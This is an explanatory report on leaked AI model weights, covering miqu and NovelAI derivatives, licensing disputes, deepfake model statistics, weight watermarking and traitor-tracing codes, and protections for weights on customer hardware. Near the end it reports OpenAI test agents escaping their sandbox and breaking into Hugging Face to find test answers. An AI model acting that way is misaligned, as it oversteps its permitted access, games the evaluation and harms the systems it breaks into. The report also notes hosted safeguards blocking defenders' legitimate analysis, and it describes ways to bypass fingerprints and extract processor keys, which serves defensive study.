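Weights are harder to rewrite than code, because a new set that behaves like the original has to be trained and can't be produced overnight with a coding tool. Existing weights are easy to alter, however. Quantising, merging or further training can change most of the numbers in a file, and a website that searches only for exact copies will then miss the altered version.

### From a quantised file to new models

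Miqudev had published only quantised files. These are good for running a model, but the usual tools for training and merging are designed for 16-bit weights, so the user 152334H converted the 5-bit file to 16 bits. Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a listing from a service that runs models for its users, dates the conversion to 30 January, two days after the leak.

The conversion made miqu nearly three times as large but could not restore the lost precision. Suppose each 5-bit weight in a block can take one of 32 values, from −0.80 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.3372 is then stored as 0.35, as is every other weight between 0.325 and 0.375. The usual 16-bit format distinguishes about 200 values in that range. Converting the file back writes 0.35 in the longer format, but nothing in the file shows which of the 200 values was there originally.

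The conversion was unquantised only in its format, which was easy to misunderstand. VentureBeat quoted the machine learning scientist Maxime Labonne, who called it "a good unquantized version of miqu" and expected further-trained versions to beat GPT-4 "pretty soon".

A conversion can also scramble a model, because the two file formats arrange some of the weights differently. 152334H described the new conversion as "rotated less wrongly" than another user's earlier attempt, and checked it by giving it and the 5-bit file the same request. The first 22 words of the answers were identical, and then they diverged. This is probably because the programs that run the two files round their calculations slightly differently, which can change one word and then everything after it. The conversion could also still contain a small error.

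With a 16-bit file available, people used three main methods to make new models.

People first used the leaked weights for **further training**. Featherless' *MiquMaid v1 70B* (2024) dates one resulting model to 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. Another, Senku, scored 84.89 on the emotional-understanding test EQ-Bench, according to its creator's page, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*. The leaked 4-bit file had scored 83.5 in another user's test, so the improvement was small and may partly reflect different test conditions.

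Senku's creator also published the changes separately from the full model, as an **adapter**, a small file that adjusts another model's weights and does nothing without them. Adapters are awkward for a developer trying to stop a leak from spreading, because they contain none of the developer's own weights.

**Merging** combines existing weights without any training. The simplest example is wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*. Miqu has 80 layers, which a program normally runs through once. The hobbyist wolfram built a taller model by stacking three overlapping sections:

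1. Miqu's layers 1 to 40.
2. Layers 21 to 60.
3. Layers 41 to 80.

The result has 120 layers and about 103 billion weights, but the middle 40 layers appear twice. For *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, wolfram alternated sections of miqu with sections of another model, lzlv. According to the published recipe, 76 of the merged model's 137 layers come from miqu.

Other people blended corresponding weights from two models. Featherless' *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0* (2024) describes a blend, dated 29 February, of miqu and a storytelling model called Midnight Rose. The blend's creator, sophosympatheia, later blended it with a third model to make version 1.5.

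The Hugging Face page for 152334H's conversion lists 50 merges, 25 fine-tuned models, 13 adapters and 14 quantised versions. These counts are probably too low, because they depend on uploaders naming the model they started from. Where uploaders did name it, there is good evidence that their models derive from it, since they had little reason to invent a link to a leaked model, and anyone can repeat wolfram's recipes and compare the results.

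### Licences from people who didn't own the model

People who built on miqu disagreed about whether anyone could set terms for it. 152334H first attached the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, then replaced it with a "NOMERGE" licence. The new licence let people copy, change and sell the model but not merge it with others, and it specifically banned a program called mergekit. Judging by the 50 listed merges, few people took the ban seriously. Wolfram used mergekit for both of the models above.

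Both licences probably lacked legal force. If Mistral owned the copyright in the weights, 152334H could not give others permission to use them, and if nobody owned it, there was no copyright to license. Wolfram argued that machine-made weights can't be copyrighted and that no one can restrict their use once they are public. Wolfram also thought it fair for people to have free access to models trained on the public's own writing, but credited Mistral as the original developer and urged visitors to use its "newer, better, official models".

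Sophosympatheia was more cautious. In a warning repeated in *sophosympatheia Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, the creator said that all models derived from miqu were suitable only for personal use and that users took on any legal risk that came with leaked weights. "Mistral has been cool about it so far," the creator added.

Other services went beyond personal use. By 2026, Puter, a platform for app developers, was offering Midnight Miqu 1.5 through an API and describing it as built from leaked weights. Puter also stated as fact that miqu was Mistral Medium, which remains unconfirmed. Mistral may have decided that a model from 2023 wasn't worth a legal dispute, but tolerating this use doesn't license it, and Mistral could still object.

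### Did Anything V3 come from NovelAI's weights?

It is harder to establish whether the image models that people associate with NovelAI's leak were derived from the leaked weights. The best known is Anything V3, an anime model. In the thread about Anlatan's complaints to Google, one user alleged that Anything V3's publisher had confessed to copyright infringement, and linked to a discussion on GitHub. Others dismissed this as spam. The complaints are poor evidence, because the quoted text concerns notebooks that distributed NovelAI's checkpoints and does not mention Anything V3.

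Similar pictures wouldn't settle the matter either, because anyone could have trained Stable Diffusion on Danbooru's tagged pictures, as NovelAI did, and got a model that produced pictures in much the same style.

The weights themselves would be better evidence, but the test that Zhu and colleagues used on miqu would not help here. It checks whether two models started from the same random weights, and every model made from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did. An investigator would have to compare what changed afterwards:

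1. Subtract Stable Diffusion 1.4's weights from NovelAI's, which leaves the changes NovelAI made.
2. Subtract them from the suspect model's weights too.
3. Check whether the two sets of changes match, or are in a steady proportion.

For example, if a weight is 0.200 in Stable Diffusion, 0.230 in NovelAI's model and 0.215 in the suspect model, the suspect model has half of NovelAI's change. One such match could easily be a coincidence, but a similar pattern across hundreds of millions of weights would be very strong evidence of a merge.

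Nobody in the thread offered a comparison like this. Anything V3 may well descend from the stolen weights, but the allegation that it does is based on a reported confession.

The same uncertainty applies to any later model merged from Anything V3, and the evidence weakens with each merge. If every merge takes half of its weights from the previous model and half from an unrelated one, only an eighth of NovelAI's original change is left after three merges. Further training makes that remainder even harder to detect.

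### NovelAI publishes the model itself

In 2024, NovelAI published the weights of its first anime model, which it described as its oldest. Anyone investigating Anything V3 can now compare it with an authentic copy of those weights.

The company allowed research and personal use and attached two licences, both of which users must obey. The open licence that came with Stable Diffusion allows commercial use, but the Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, forbids it, so users cannot use the model commercially. The Creative Commons licence also requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same terms.

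To keep the download small, NovelAI included only the main image network and the component that converts between compressed internal images and full-size ones. It told users to take any other components from Stable Diffusion 1.4. This implies that NovelAI had left the text encoder unchanged.

The release gave hobbyists a legal substitute for the stolen file, but it did not cover the leaked server code. It came more than a year after the break-in, when NovelAI was already directing visitors to newer models. The company gave up little by publishing a model that many people already had, although the non-commercial licence suggests that it still wanted to stop competitors from selling it.

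### What harm did the leaks do?

The most serious harm anyone has publicly linked to these leaks is the fake celebrity pornography that 4chan users reportedly made with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The open release came three to five days after the leak, and the same users could then have made the same pictures with a legal copy. The leak may have exposed some victims to this harm a few days earlier, but it can't account for what people did with Stable Diffusion in the following years.

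In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) of the University of Oxford found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Together, these had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs, a type of adapter that can teach an image model to draw a particular person. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person, 15 minutes and 24 GB of graphics memory.

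The researchers also examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face, and classed 2,083 as deepfake models. Flux is an image generator that the company Black Forest Labs released openly in August 2024. Of the deepfake models, 96% targeted women. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures cover models that people made from openly released ones, without needing a leaked file. The count begins three months after Stable Diffusion's open release, and the number of new celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out. In the smaller sample, 29% of the Flux models were deepfakes, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones.

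Some of the celebrity models could conceivably descend from NovelAI's stolen weights, but the study wasn't designed to detect this. Probably few do, since almost all of them were meant to produce photorealistic images and NovelAI's model produced anime.

A leak does more damage when the model can do something that openly available models can't. Miqu outperformed the open models of early 2024 on some tests, but nobody is known to have tied a specific harm to it. The best-known models derived from it are for role-play and fiction. These facts are only weak evidence that no one misused it, because Mistral can't see what people do with copies on their own computers.

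The harm to the developers is also hard to measure. Anlatan lost exclusive control of a new product three days after launch. It stayed in business and has not published an estimate of lost sales. Mistral kept delivering weights to customers.

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. In the Oxford study *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) expected this to eliminate all of the roughly 35,000 models they had counted. A host that bans a whole category can remove far more models than a copyright owner who has to list pages one at a time, and it doesn't need to establish who owns the weights. But Civitai could delete only its own copies, and users had already downloaded these models almost 15 million times.

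## Can a leaked copy be traced to the person who received it?

A developer can trace a leaked copy if it gave every recipient a slightly different one and kept a record of who got which. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the leaked miqu model "quantised (and watermarked)", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He did not explain what kind of watermark it was or whether it led Mistral to the customer, and Mistral has not said whether each customer's copy had a different one.

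If the leaked copy still had its watermark, either the mark survived quantisation or Mistral added it afterwards. Mensch may not have checked the leaked copy and may have known only that Mistral marked the copies it sent out. The mark could have been very simple, because Mistral had just "a few selected customers" and three bits can distinguish eight customers.

### Marks on a model and marks on its output

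A mark that is the same in every copy can help prove who made a model, but not who leaked it. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that proof of ownership shows only that someone broke the rules. Mistral hardly needed such proof, since Mensch could confirm that miqu was his company's model. To find the source of the leak, Mistral needed a mark that differed for each customer. Such a mark must also survive changes to the file, a capability that *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats as separate.

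Watermarks on a model's output are meant to identify machine-made content, not to trace copies of the model. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, describe a common type in which the software that runs the model slightly favours words from a secret list, so that the developer can later recognise the text. Someone who has the weights can run them with other software, which doesn't add the watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) therefore warns that such watermarks may not persist after weight theft. The invisible watermark that Stable Diffusion's official script added to pictures had the same weakness. Developers can train an output pattern into the weights instead, but it won't identify a recipient if every copy has the same pattern.

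Researchers use "fingerprint" both for marks that a developer adds and for traits that a model has anyway. The test that linked miqu to Llama 2 relied on traits that nobody had added deliberately. Every copy of a model shares these traits, so they can't show which copy leaked.

### Writing bits into the weights

Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, distinguish marks in a network's weights from marks in its responses to particular inputs. An early method of marking the weights comes from Uchida and colleagues' *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In outline, it works like this:

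1. The developer chooses a group of weights and a string of bits, such as a customer's code number.
2. For each bit, the developer generates a secret list of random numbers, one for each weight. Together, these lists are the key.
3. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its number in the list and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0.
4. To write the bits, the developer trains the model with a penalty for totals that have the wrong sign. The weights then settle on values that do the model's normal job and also give the right bits.

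Uchida and colleagues put 256 bits into one part of a small image classifier this way. The bits can all share the same weights because lists of random numbers hardly interfere with each other (*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, 2021).

Training a large model separately for each customer would be expensive, so some newer methods adjust the finished weights directly. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) does this using multipliers of +1 and −1. Suppose a bit depends on four weights, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and the key multiplies them by +1, +1, −1 and −1. The total is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.4, which is negative, so the bit reads as 0. To store a 1 with some margin for later damage, the developer might aim for a total of 0.1, which is 0.5 higher. Moving each weight by 0.125 in the direction of its multiplier gives 0.425, −0.075, −0.025 and 0.275, which brings the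 total to 0.1.

When each bit of the mark is spread over thousands of weights instead of four, each weight has to change far less. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues needed about 12 minutes to choose suitable weights and 42 seconds to write a mark.

The developer can read a mark like this only if it has the leaked file. This would not have been a problem with miqu, which anyone could download, but it would be if a company were secretly running a leaked model behind a website.

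### Training in secret answers

A developer can also teach a model unusual answers to secret prompts, then check a suspect model just by asking it questions. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, create these prompts and answers as follows:

1. Generate a prompt that looks like an ordinary request.
2. Rank the tokens with which the unmarked model might begin its answer, from most to least likely. Skip those at the top that together account for 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. The result is usually a sensible but uncommon answer.
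3. Train the model a little further to give this answer, while keeping its weights close to the original so that it doesn't get worse at other tasks.
4. Later, send the prompts to the suspect model and count how many answers match.

The developer picks each answer at random from three tokens, so an unrelated model has at most a one in three chance of matching it. Its chance of matching 20 independently chosen answers is at most 1 in 3²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. The developer gives each copy a different set of prompts to identify its recipient.

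Once a developer reveals a prompt as evidence, anyone running a leaked copy can block it, so the prompt usually can't be used again. The developer therefore needs many prompts in reserve. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 prompts into an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without a significant loss of quality.

Liu and colleagues combine secret trigger prompts with changes to the weights in models that are divided into experts, such as Mixtral. Each of 16 triggers makes the model use one of four chosen experts, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. The developer trains 64 adapters once, one for each pairing of trigger and expert, then merges a different selection of 16 into each customer's copy. The developer can read a copy's code from its weights, or with slightly less certainty from its answers.

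### The chance of accusing the wrong recipient

Telling 1,000 recipients apart takes at least 10 bits, because 9 bits give only 512 codes and 10 give 1,024. But with 10 bits, nearly every code is assigned to someone, so a single misread bit would usually point to an innocent recipient.

A longer code leaves most combinations unused. Suppose each recipient gets a random 64-bit code, and the developer reads 64 bits from a leaked copy. The probability that an innocent recipient's code matches all of them is 1 in 2⁶⁴. If the developer allows up to four wrong bits, every code that differs from the one it read in at most four places counts as a match. There are 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121 such codes, so the probability rises to 679,121 / 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 27 trillion.

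| Wrong bits allowed, out of 64 | Chance that one innocent recipient matches | Chance that any of 999 innocent recipients matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 18 quintillion | 1 in 18 quadrillion |
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | 1 in 27 billion |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 16 | 1 in 26,000 | 3.8% |

The developer can therefore accuse a customer with confidence even if the mark is damaged, as long as no more than about eight bits are wrong.

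Shorter marks are more likely to match by chance. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 32 bits and accepted a match if at least 24 were right. By the same calculation, a random code passes this test 0.35% of the time, which fits their result of one false match in 200 attempts. That may be good enough to check one person's claim, but a search through 1,000 recipients would falsely match three or four of them on average. To prevent this, the developer would have to accept only much closer matches or use a longer code.

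These calculations also assume that a wrong key gives random bits, which isn't true of every method. When Zhang and colleagues tried 50 wrong keys on each of four marks made with an older method called ELLMark, 176 of the 200 attempts produced a false match. A developer should test its own method with wrong keys before accusing anyone.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, did a similar calculation for a method that checks 50 places in the weights. With a wrong key, each place has a 20% chance of passing, and the method requires at least 30 of the 50 to pass. With 100,000 users, the chance that a leaked copy matches any innocent user is 0.007%. The right key should still succeed more than 99.9% of the time after further training.

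### When recipients compare copies

Recipients who work together can defeat a code that would easily identify any one of them. Suppose one customer has the code 10110010 and another has 10011010. Their copies differ in the third and fifth bits. If they combine the copies, the other six bits normally stay the same, but each of these two could end up as 0 or 1. The result might be 10010010, which could be the code of an innocent third customer.

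Tracing gets harder as more recipients combine their copies. Five people with random 64-bit codes all have the same bit in only about four places. Four bits can't single out anyone among 1,000 recipients, since about 60 would match by chance. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that with several existing fingerprinting methods for image generators, users could easily combine their copies into one whose mark did not reliably match any of theirs.

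*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) showed how long a code must be to identify at least one member of a colluding group. For each position in the code, the developer picks a secret probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. In positions where almost everyone has a 0, even a fairly large group will often have only 0s, so a 1 there in the leaked copy is strong evidence against the few people who received it.

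According to *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011), the original Tardos code needs 100 × *c*² × ln(*n*/*ε*) bits, where *c* is the number of recipients who collude, *n* is the total number of recipients and *ε* is the acceptable chance of accusing someone innocent. With 1,000 recipients and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false accusation, the developer needs about 5,500 bits to catch one of two colluders, 34,500 to catch one of five and 138,000 to catch one of ten.

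Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues later calculated in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* that codes about a fifth as long are enough at typical error rates, which would be about 1,100 bits for two colluders. But Tardos proved that the length of any such code must grow with at least the square of the number of colluders. Doubling the number of colluders makes the code four times as long, whereas going from 1,000 recipients to a million makes it only 50% longer. An older code by Boneh and Shaw grew with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), so doubling that number made the code 16 times as long.

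Some recent experiments used much shorter codes to catch groups that combined their copies in a predictable way. Liu and colleagues tested groups that averaged their weights. If two of five members have the same symbol in their codes, it appears in the average at two-fifths of its normal strength, so the developer can work out how many members had each symbol. With 16 symbols per code, the method identified every member of groups of up to five among 10,000 licensees. The study also found at least one culprit in a group of 100, its highest figure, but that test had only 100 licensees, so any accusation would have been correct.

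Nasery and colleagues tested their method against groups of three recipients who compared their models' answers and tried to hide the differences. They assigned each secret prompt to about a quarter of 2,048 copies, chosen at random. With about 500 prompts per copy, the method almost always identified at least one of the three recipients.

### How well marks survive changes to a model

People quantised, retrained and merged miqu within weeks of the leak, so a useful mark has to survive such changes. Researchers have tested whether marks survive them on a range of models.

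| Study | Models | Marks | After quantisation | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma (2 to 8 billion weights) | A separate key for each user | 100% detected at 4 bits, except 84% for Gemma with many users | Over 98% detected, by calculation |
| Nasery and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Up to 24,576 secret prompts | Not reported | 77% of 1,024 prompts still worked, and over 60% of 8,192 |
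| Zhang and colleagues | OPT (125 million to 1.3 billion) | Up to 12 marks in one model, or one of 512 bits | All bits correct at 8 bits per weight, over 90% at 4 | All bits correct after normal training, 78% after the most aggressive |
| Liu and colleagues | Five mixture-of-experts models (7 to 30 billion) | A different code in each of up to 10,000 copies | About 97% of symbols or more at 4 bits | At least 98% of symbols |

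Liu and colleagues correctly identified all 10,000 unmodified copies from their weights. In a smaller test that used only the models' written answers, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full.

Dai and colleagues tested merging as well. Their method slightly changes how a model represents facts it has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so removing the mark risks damaging that knowledge. The mark can hold up to 1,024 bits. Across six models and several kinds of modification, including quantisation, further training and merging, an average of 0.95% of bits were wrong. At that rate, a 64-bit code would average less than one wrong bit, well within the limit of four or eight errors. Results for particular merges could be much worse than the average, though. *EditMark* (2025), whose method also edits what a model has learned, reports that its 128-bit marks were largely intact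 after one round of further training.

These results suggest that a good mark could have survived much of what happened to miqu. The largest leaked file used 5.7 bits per weight, more than in the 4-bit tests, but the smallest used only 3.0. Liu and colleagues could still read their marks at 3 bits, although they quantised only some of each model's weights. All the models in the table were smaller than miqu.

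A mark can also make a model slightly worse. The marked models in Liu and colleagues' study kept 96.9% of their original accuracy on average, but one, Moonlight, fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on school maths problems. Customers testing a new model might well notice such a drop.

Marks survive ordinary changes to a model more easily than deliberate attempts to avoid detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) completely bypassed ten recent schemes for identifying a model from its answers, while keeping the models useful. An over-enthusiastic employee probably wouldn't go to that trouble, but a competitor might. Marks are therefore more likely to identify people who leak a model casually than those who plan it.

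### What a match would prove

A customer's code in a leaked file shows whose copy it came from, but not who leaked it. An intruder could have stolen the file from the customer, or the customer could have shared it with a contractor. If all of a company's employees use the same copy, the code identifies only the company. Mistral could not have learned from a shared code that a customer's employee was responsible, so it must have had other evidence or made an assumption.

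A leak can be traced to one person only if the developer or the customer issues a separate copy to each person. Even AlphaFold 3's identifiers may not narrow a leak down to one person, because a whole organisation can share one approved copy.

The customer might also dispute the match, because a developer that keeps the unmarked original and all the codes could produce a file with any customer's mark. The developer's case would be stronger if, before the leak, an independent party had recorded which code each customer received.

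To mark copies individually in a gated release, the host would have to give every approved applicant a different file. Storing separate copies of Stable Diffusion's 4.27 GB checkpoint for 1,000 researchers would take about 4.3 TB, unless the host made each copy on request. Marking copies this way is affordable, and it could have shown who leaked Stable Diffusion, or at least whose copy leaked.

Tracing a leak doesn't recover the file, so the main benefit may be to discourage leaks. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several participants train together, argues that marks can deter even people who combine their copies, because they can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught. But marks can only deter recipients who know about them. Whatever watermark miqu had did not stop the employee from leaking it, and the employee may not have known about it.

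Marks on customers' copies help little when an intruder steals the developer's own copy. Liu and colleagues assume that the unmarked original stays secret, and if it leaks, there is no recipient to identify. A developer can also mark the copies on its own servers, which *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends as a cheap way to investigate where stolen weights came from. If NovelAI had marked its copies, it might have learned which of its systems the intruder copied the model from, but not who the intruder was.

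## Could the same leaks happen with the ways outsiders get unreleased models in 2026?

Most outsiders with access to a restricted model in 2026 have only hosted access, so they have no weights to leak. A leak like miqu's is still possible where a developer puts weights on a customer's or a government's machines, and gated downloads are about as vulnerable to leaks as they were in 2022.

| Arrangement | Example | Can the recipient copy the weights? | Closest earlier case |
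|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access by application | Anthropic's Mythos models | No | NovelAI, whose weights leaked through a break-in |
| Preview for selected users | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | No | Stable Diffusion's beta testers, who had no file to leak |
| Weights on a customer's or government's machines | OpenAI's model at Los Alamos; Gemini on isolated servers | Possibly, depending on how the developer protects them | Miqu |
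| Gated download | AlphaFold 3 | Yes | Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 |

### Applying to use a model

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for security teams and life scientists whose organisations pass vetting. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers pay by the token, and the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. These terms imply that the model runs on machines controlled by Anthropic or a cloud provider. Anthropic is also preparing an option that lets customers store their prompts and the model's answers, but not the weights, on their own infrastructure.

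Anthropic has steadily widened this access. It extended Project Glasswing, the programme through which it first shared a Mythos model, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said it also intended to give many more organisations Mythos-level capabilities for specific defensive tasks. Some customers get only the results of the model's work. For example, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code for security flaws through a separate product. Each new customer makes misuse somewhat more likely, but none receives a copy of the weights.

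Google gave a select group of cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026, then opened it to subscribers, developers and businesses about two weeks later (Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*; Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Stable Diffusion's research stage lasted almost as long, at twelve days, but its researchers could download the model, while Google offers Carbon through its own apps and API.

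Google has published detailed terms for a similar group of users. Its Fairwind Program gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms early access to its cybersecurity models. Flynn (2026) announced the program in September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, when it had more than 650 partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's background. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must require each employee to log in individually with a phishing-resistant method, and must track what employees do. They may not share or resell their access.

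Stability AI's research licences also forbade sharing, but the company could not see whether researchers obeyed. The developer of a hosted model can check its logs for signs of a shared account, such as one employee's login being used in two countries at once.

### When early users share their access

The clearest case of authorised testers deliberately giving the public access to a hosted model is a protest over Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In November 2024, about 300 artists and other testers had early access to Sora. On 26 November, a group of them put up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could generate videos with it, apparently using testers' credentials. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid testing and publicity.

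OpenAI suspended early access after about three hours. The page stopped working and nobody was left with a copy of Sora, though OpenAI couldn't take back the videos visitors had already made. The suspension also cut off testers who had taken no part in the protest. As with miqu, people the developer had trusted gave the public something they had no permission to share, but miqu's files were still on Hugging Face ten months after the leak.

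The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 lasted longer. The group, whose members talked in a private Discord channel, got access on the day Anthropic announced the model and had been using it for about two weeks when Bloomberg broke the story. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* criticised Anthropic for relying on a contractor's environment instead of technical controls.

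This case shows that a developer's power to cut off access is useful only once it notices the problem. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the security executive David Lindner said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He offered no direct evidence, and even if he was right, his claim was about using the model, not obtaining its weights.

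A developer can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, while the model was under US export controls. The company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic could not have enforced the withdrawal if customers had held the weights.

### Weights on a customer's or government's machines

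Some customers can't send their data to a developer's servers, such as those that handle state secrets. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would deploy one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists at three national laboratories. The same year, Google began offering Gemini on servers that customers can keep in their own buildings, including an "air-gapped" version with no connection to the internet or to Google.

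In both cases the weights have to be on the machines at the customer's site, because a model can't run without them. But not everyone who uses the model can necessarily open the weights file. A scientist at Los Alamos may see only a chat window, as an Anthropic customer does, while a few administrators look after the machine that runs the model. Those administrators are in much the same position as the employee who leaked miqu.

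A repeat is less likely at a nuclear weapons laboratory, where staff undergo security vetting and risk prison if they remove classified material. They would also have to get the file out of the building, and a frontier model can be many times larger than the 25.5 GB version of miqu. But a government machine is a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services, which would have no reason to publish what they took.

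Giving a government access to a model doesn't always mean handing over the weights. According to Google Cloud, Google DeepMind's access programme for all 17 US national laboratories began with AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini. Google can run a service like that from its own data centres.

Mistral still delivers models to ordinary companies' infrastructure, as it did before the miqu leak. These deliveries most closely match the circumstances of that leak. The risk of another leak this way depends on protections that Mistral and its customers have mostly not described publicly.

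### Protecting weights on someone else's hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or in transit, so someone who stole a disk could not read the weights on it. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an administrator could normally copy them then.

"Confidential computing" is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed-off part of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read, and the developer releases the key only after checking what software is running there. A typical arrangement works like this:

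1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends the customer the encrypted file and keeps the key on its own server.
2. When the customer's machine starts, its processor calculates a hash of the software in the sealed-off area.
3. The processor signs this hash with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, and sends the result to the developer's server.
4. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash matches software the developer has approved.
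5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the sealed-off area can read.

If an employee adds a line to the software that would save the weights to a disk, the software's hash changes, so the check in step 4 fails and the machine never gets the key.

This assumes that the approved software has no flaw that could leak the weights, and that nobody can extract the chip's secret. The second assumption is weak when the attacker owns the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including signing keys in some cases. With a signing key, an attacker can forge the message in step 3 and have the weights decrypted on an unprotected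 machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker rarely has but a customer's technician may have every day.

Air-gapped servers can't contact the developer for a key, so the key server has to be on the customer's site as well. The developer can then no longer cut off the model remotely. The developer could issue keys that expire and send someone to renew them, but this works only if the customer can't tamper with the machine's clock.

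Another approach is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic announced such limits for its own systems in May 2025. They work because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. For example, a service that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 40 kilobytes a second. If the network were capped at that rate, a thief using all of it would need 289 days to remove a 1-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut this to 72 days, which would still give defenders time to notice.

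The calculation assumes that the weights can leave only over the network, so it doesn't cover someone who carries away a disk. On a customer's premises, the customer's staff also control the network, so the developer can't rely on a data limit to stop the staff from taking the weights, although the staff can use one to stop an intruder.

These protections would have made miqu harder to leak, but they conflict with the full access to weights and code that Mistral was selling. A sealed copy would still let a bank keep its data in its own building, but the bank could inspect or modify the model only in ways the approved software allowed. Some customers want the weights specifically to avoid such restrictions.

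### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores private and gated models for many developers, so a serious break-in there could leak weights from all of them at once. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face said the models did not access any private or gated model files.

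Hugging Face's conclusions became firmer over time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models but was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the fuller account to 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with the test.

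The agents reached more than those datasets, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents also downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code and gained administrator-level control of part of its production systems.

Hugging Face based its findings on about 17,600 recovered actions, a detailed but not necessarily complete record. The agents were also looking for test answers, so the fact that they left other people's models alone is poor evidence about what an intruder who wanted weights could have reached with the same level of control.

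The incident also gave companies a new reason to want their own copies of model weights. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with openly published weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

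OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). This lets Hugging Face use OpenAI's models for defence but does not solve the problem of sending sensitive logs to an outside company.

OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had done most of the hacking, and restricted its own researchers' access to it. OpenAI could do this because the prototype was still on its systems.

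### Should outside auditors get the weights?

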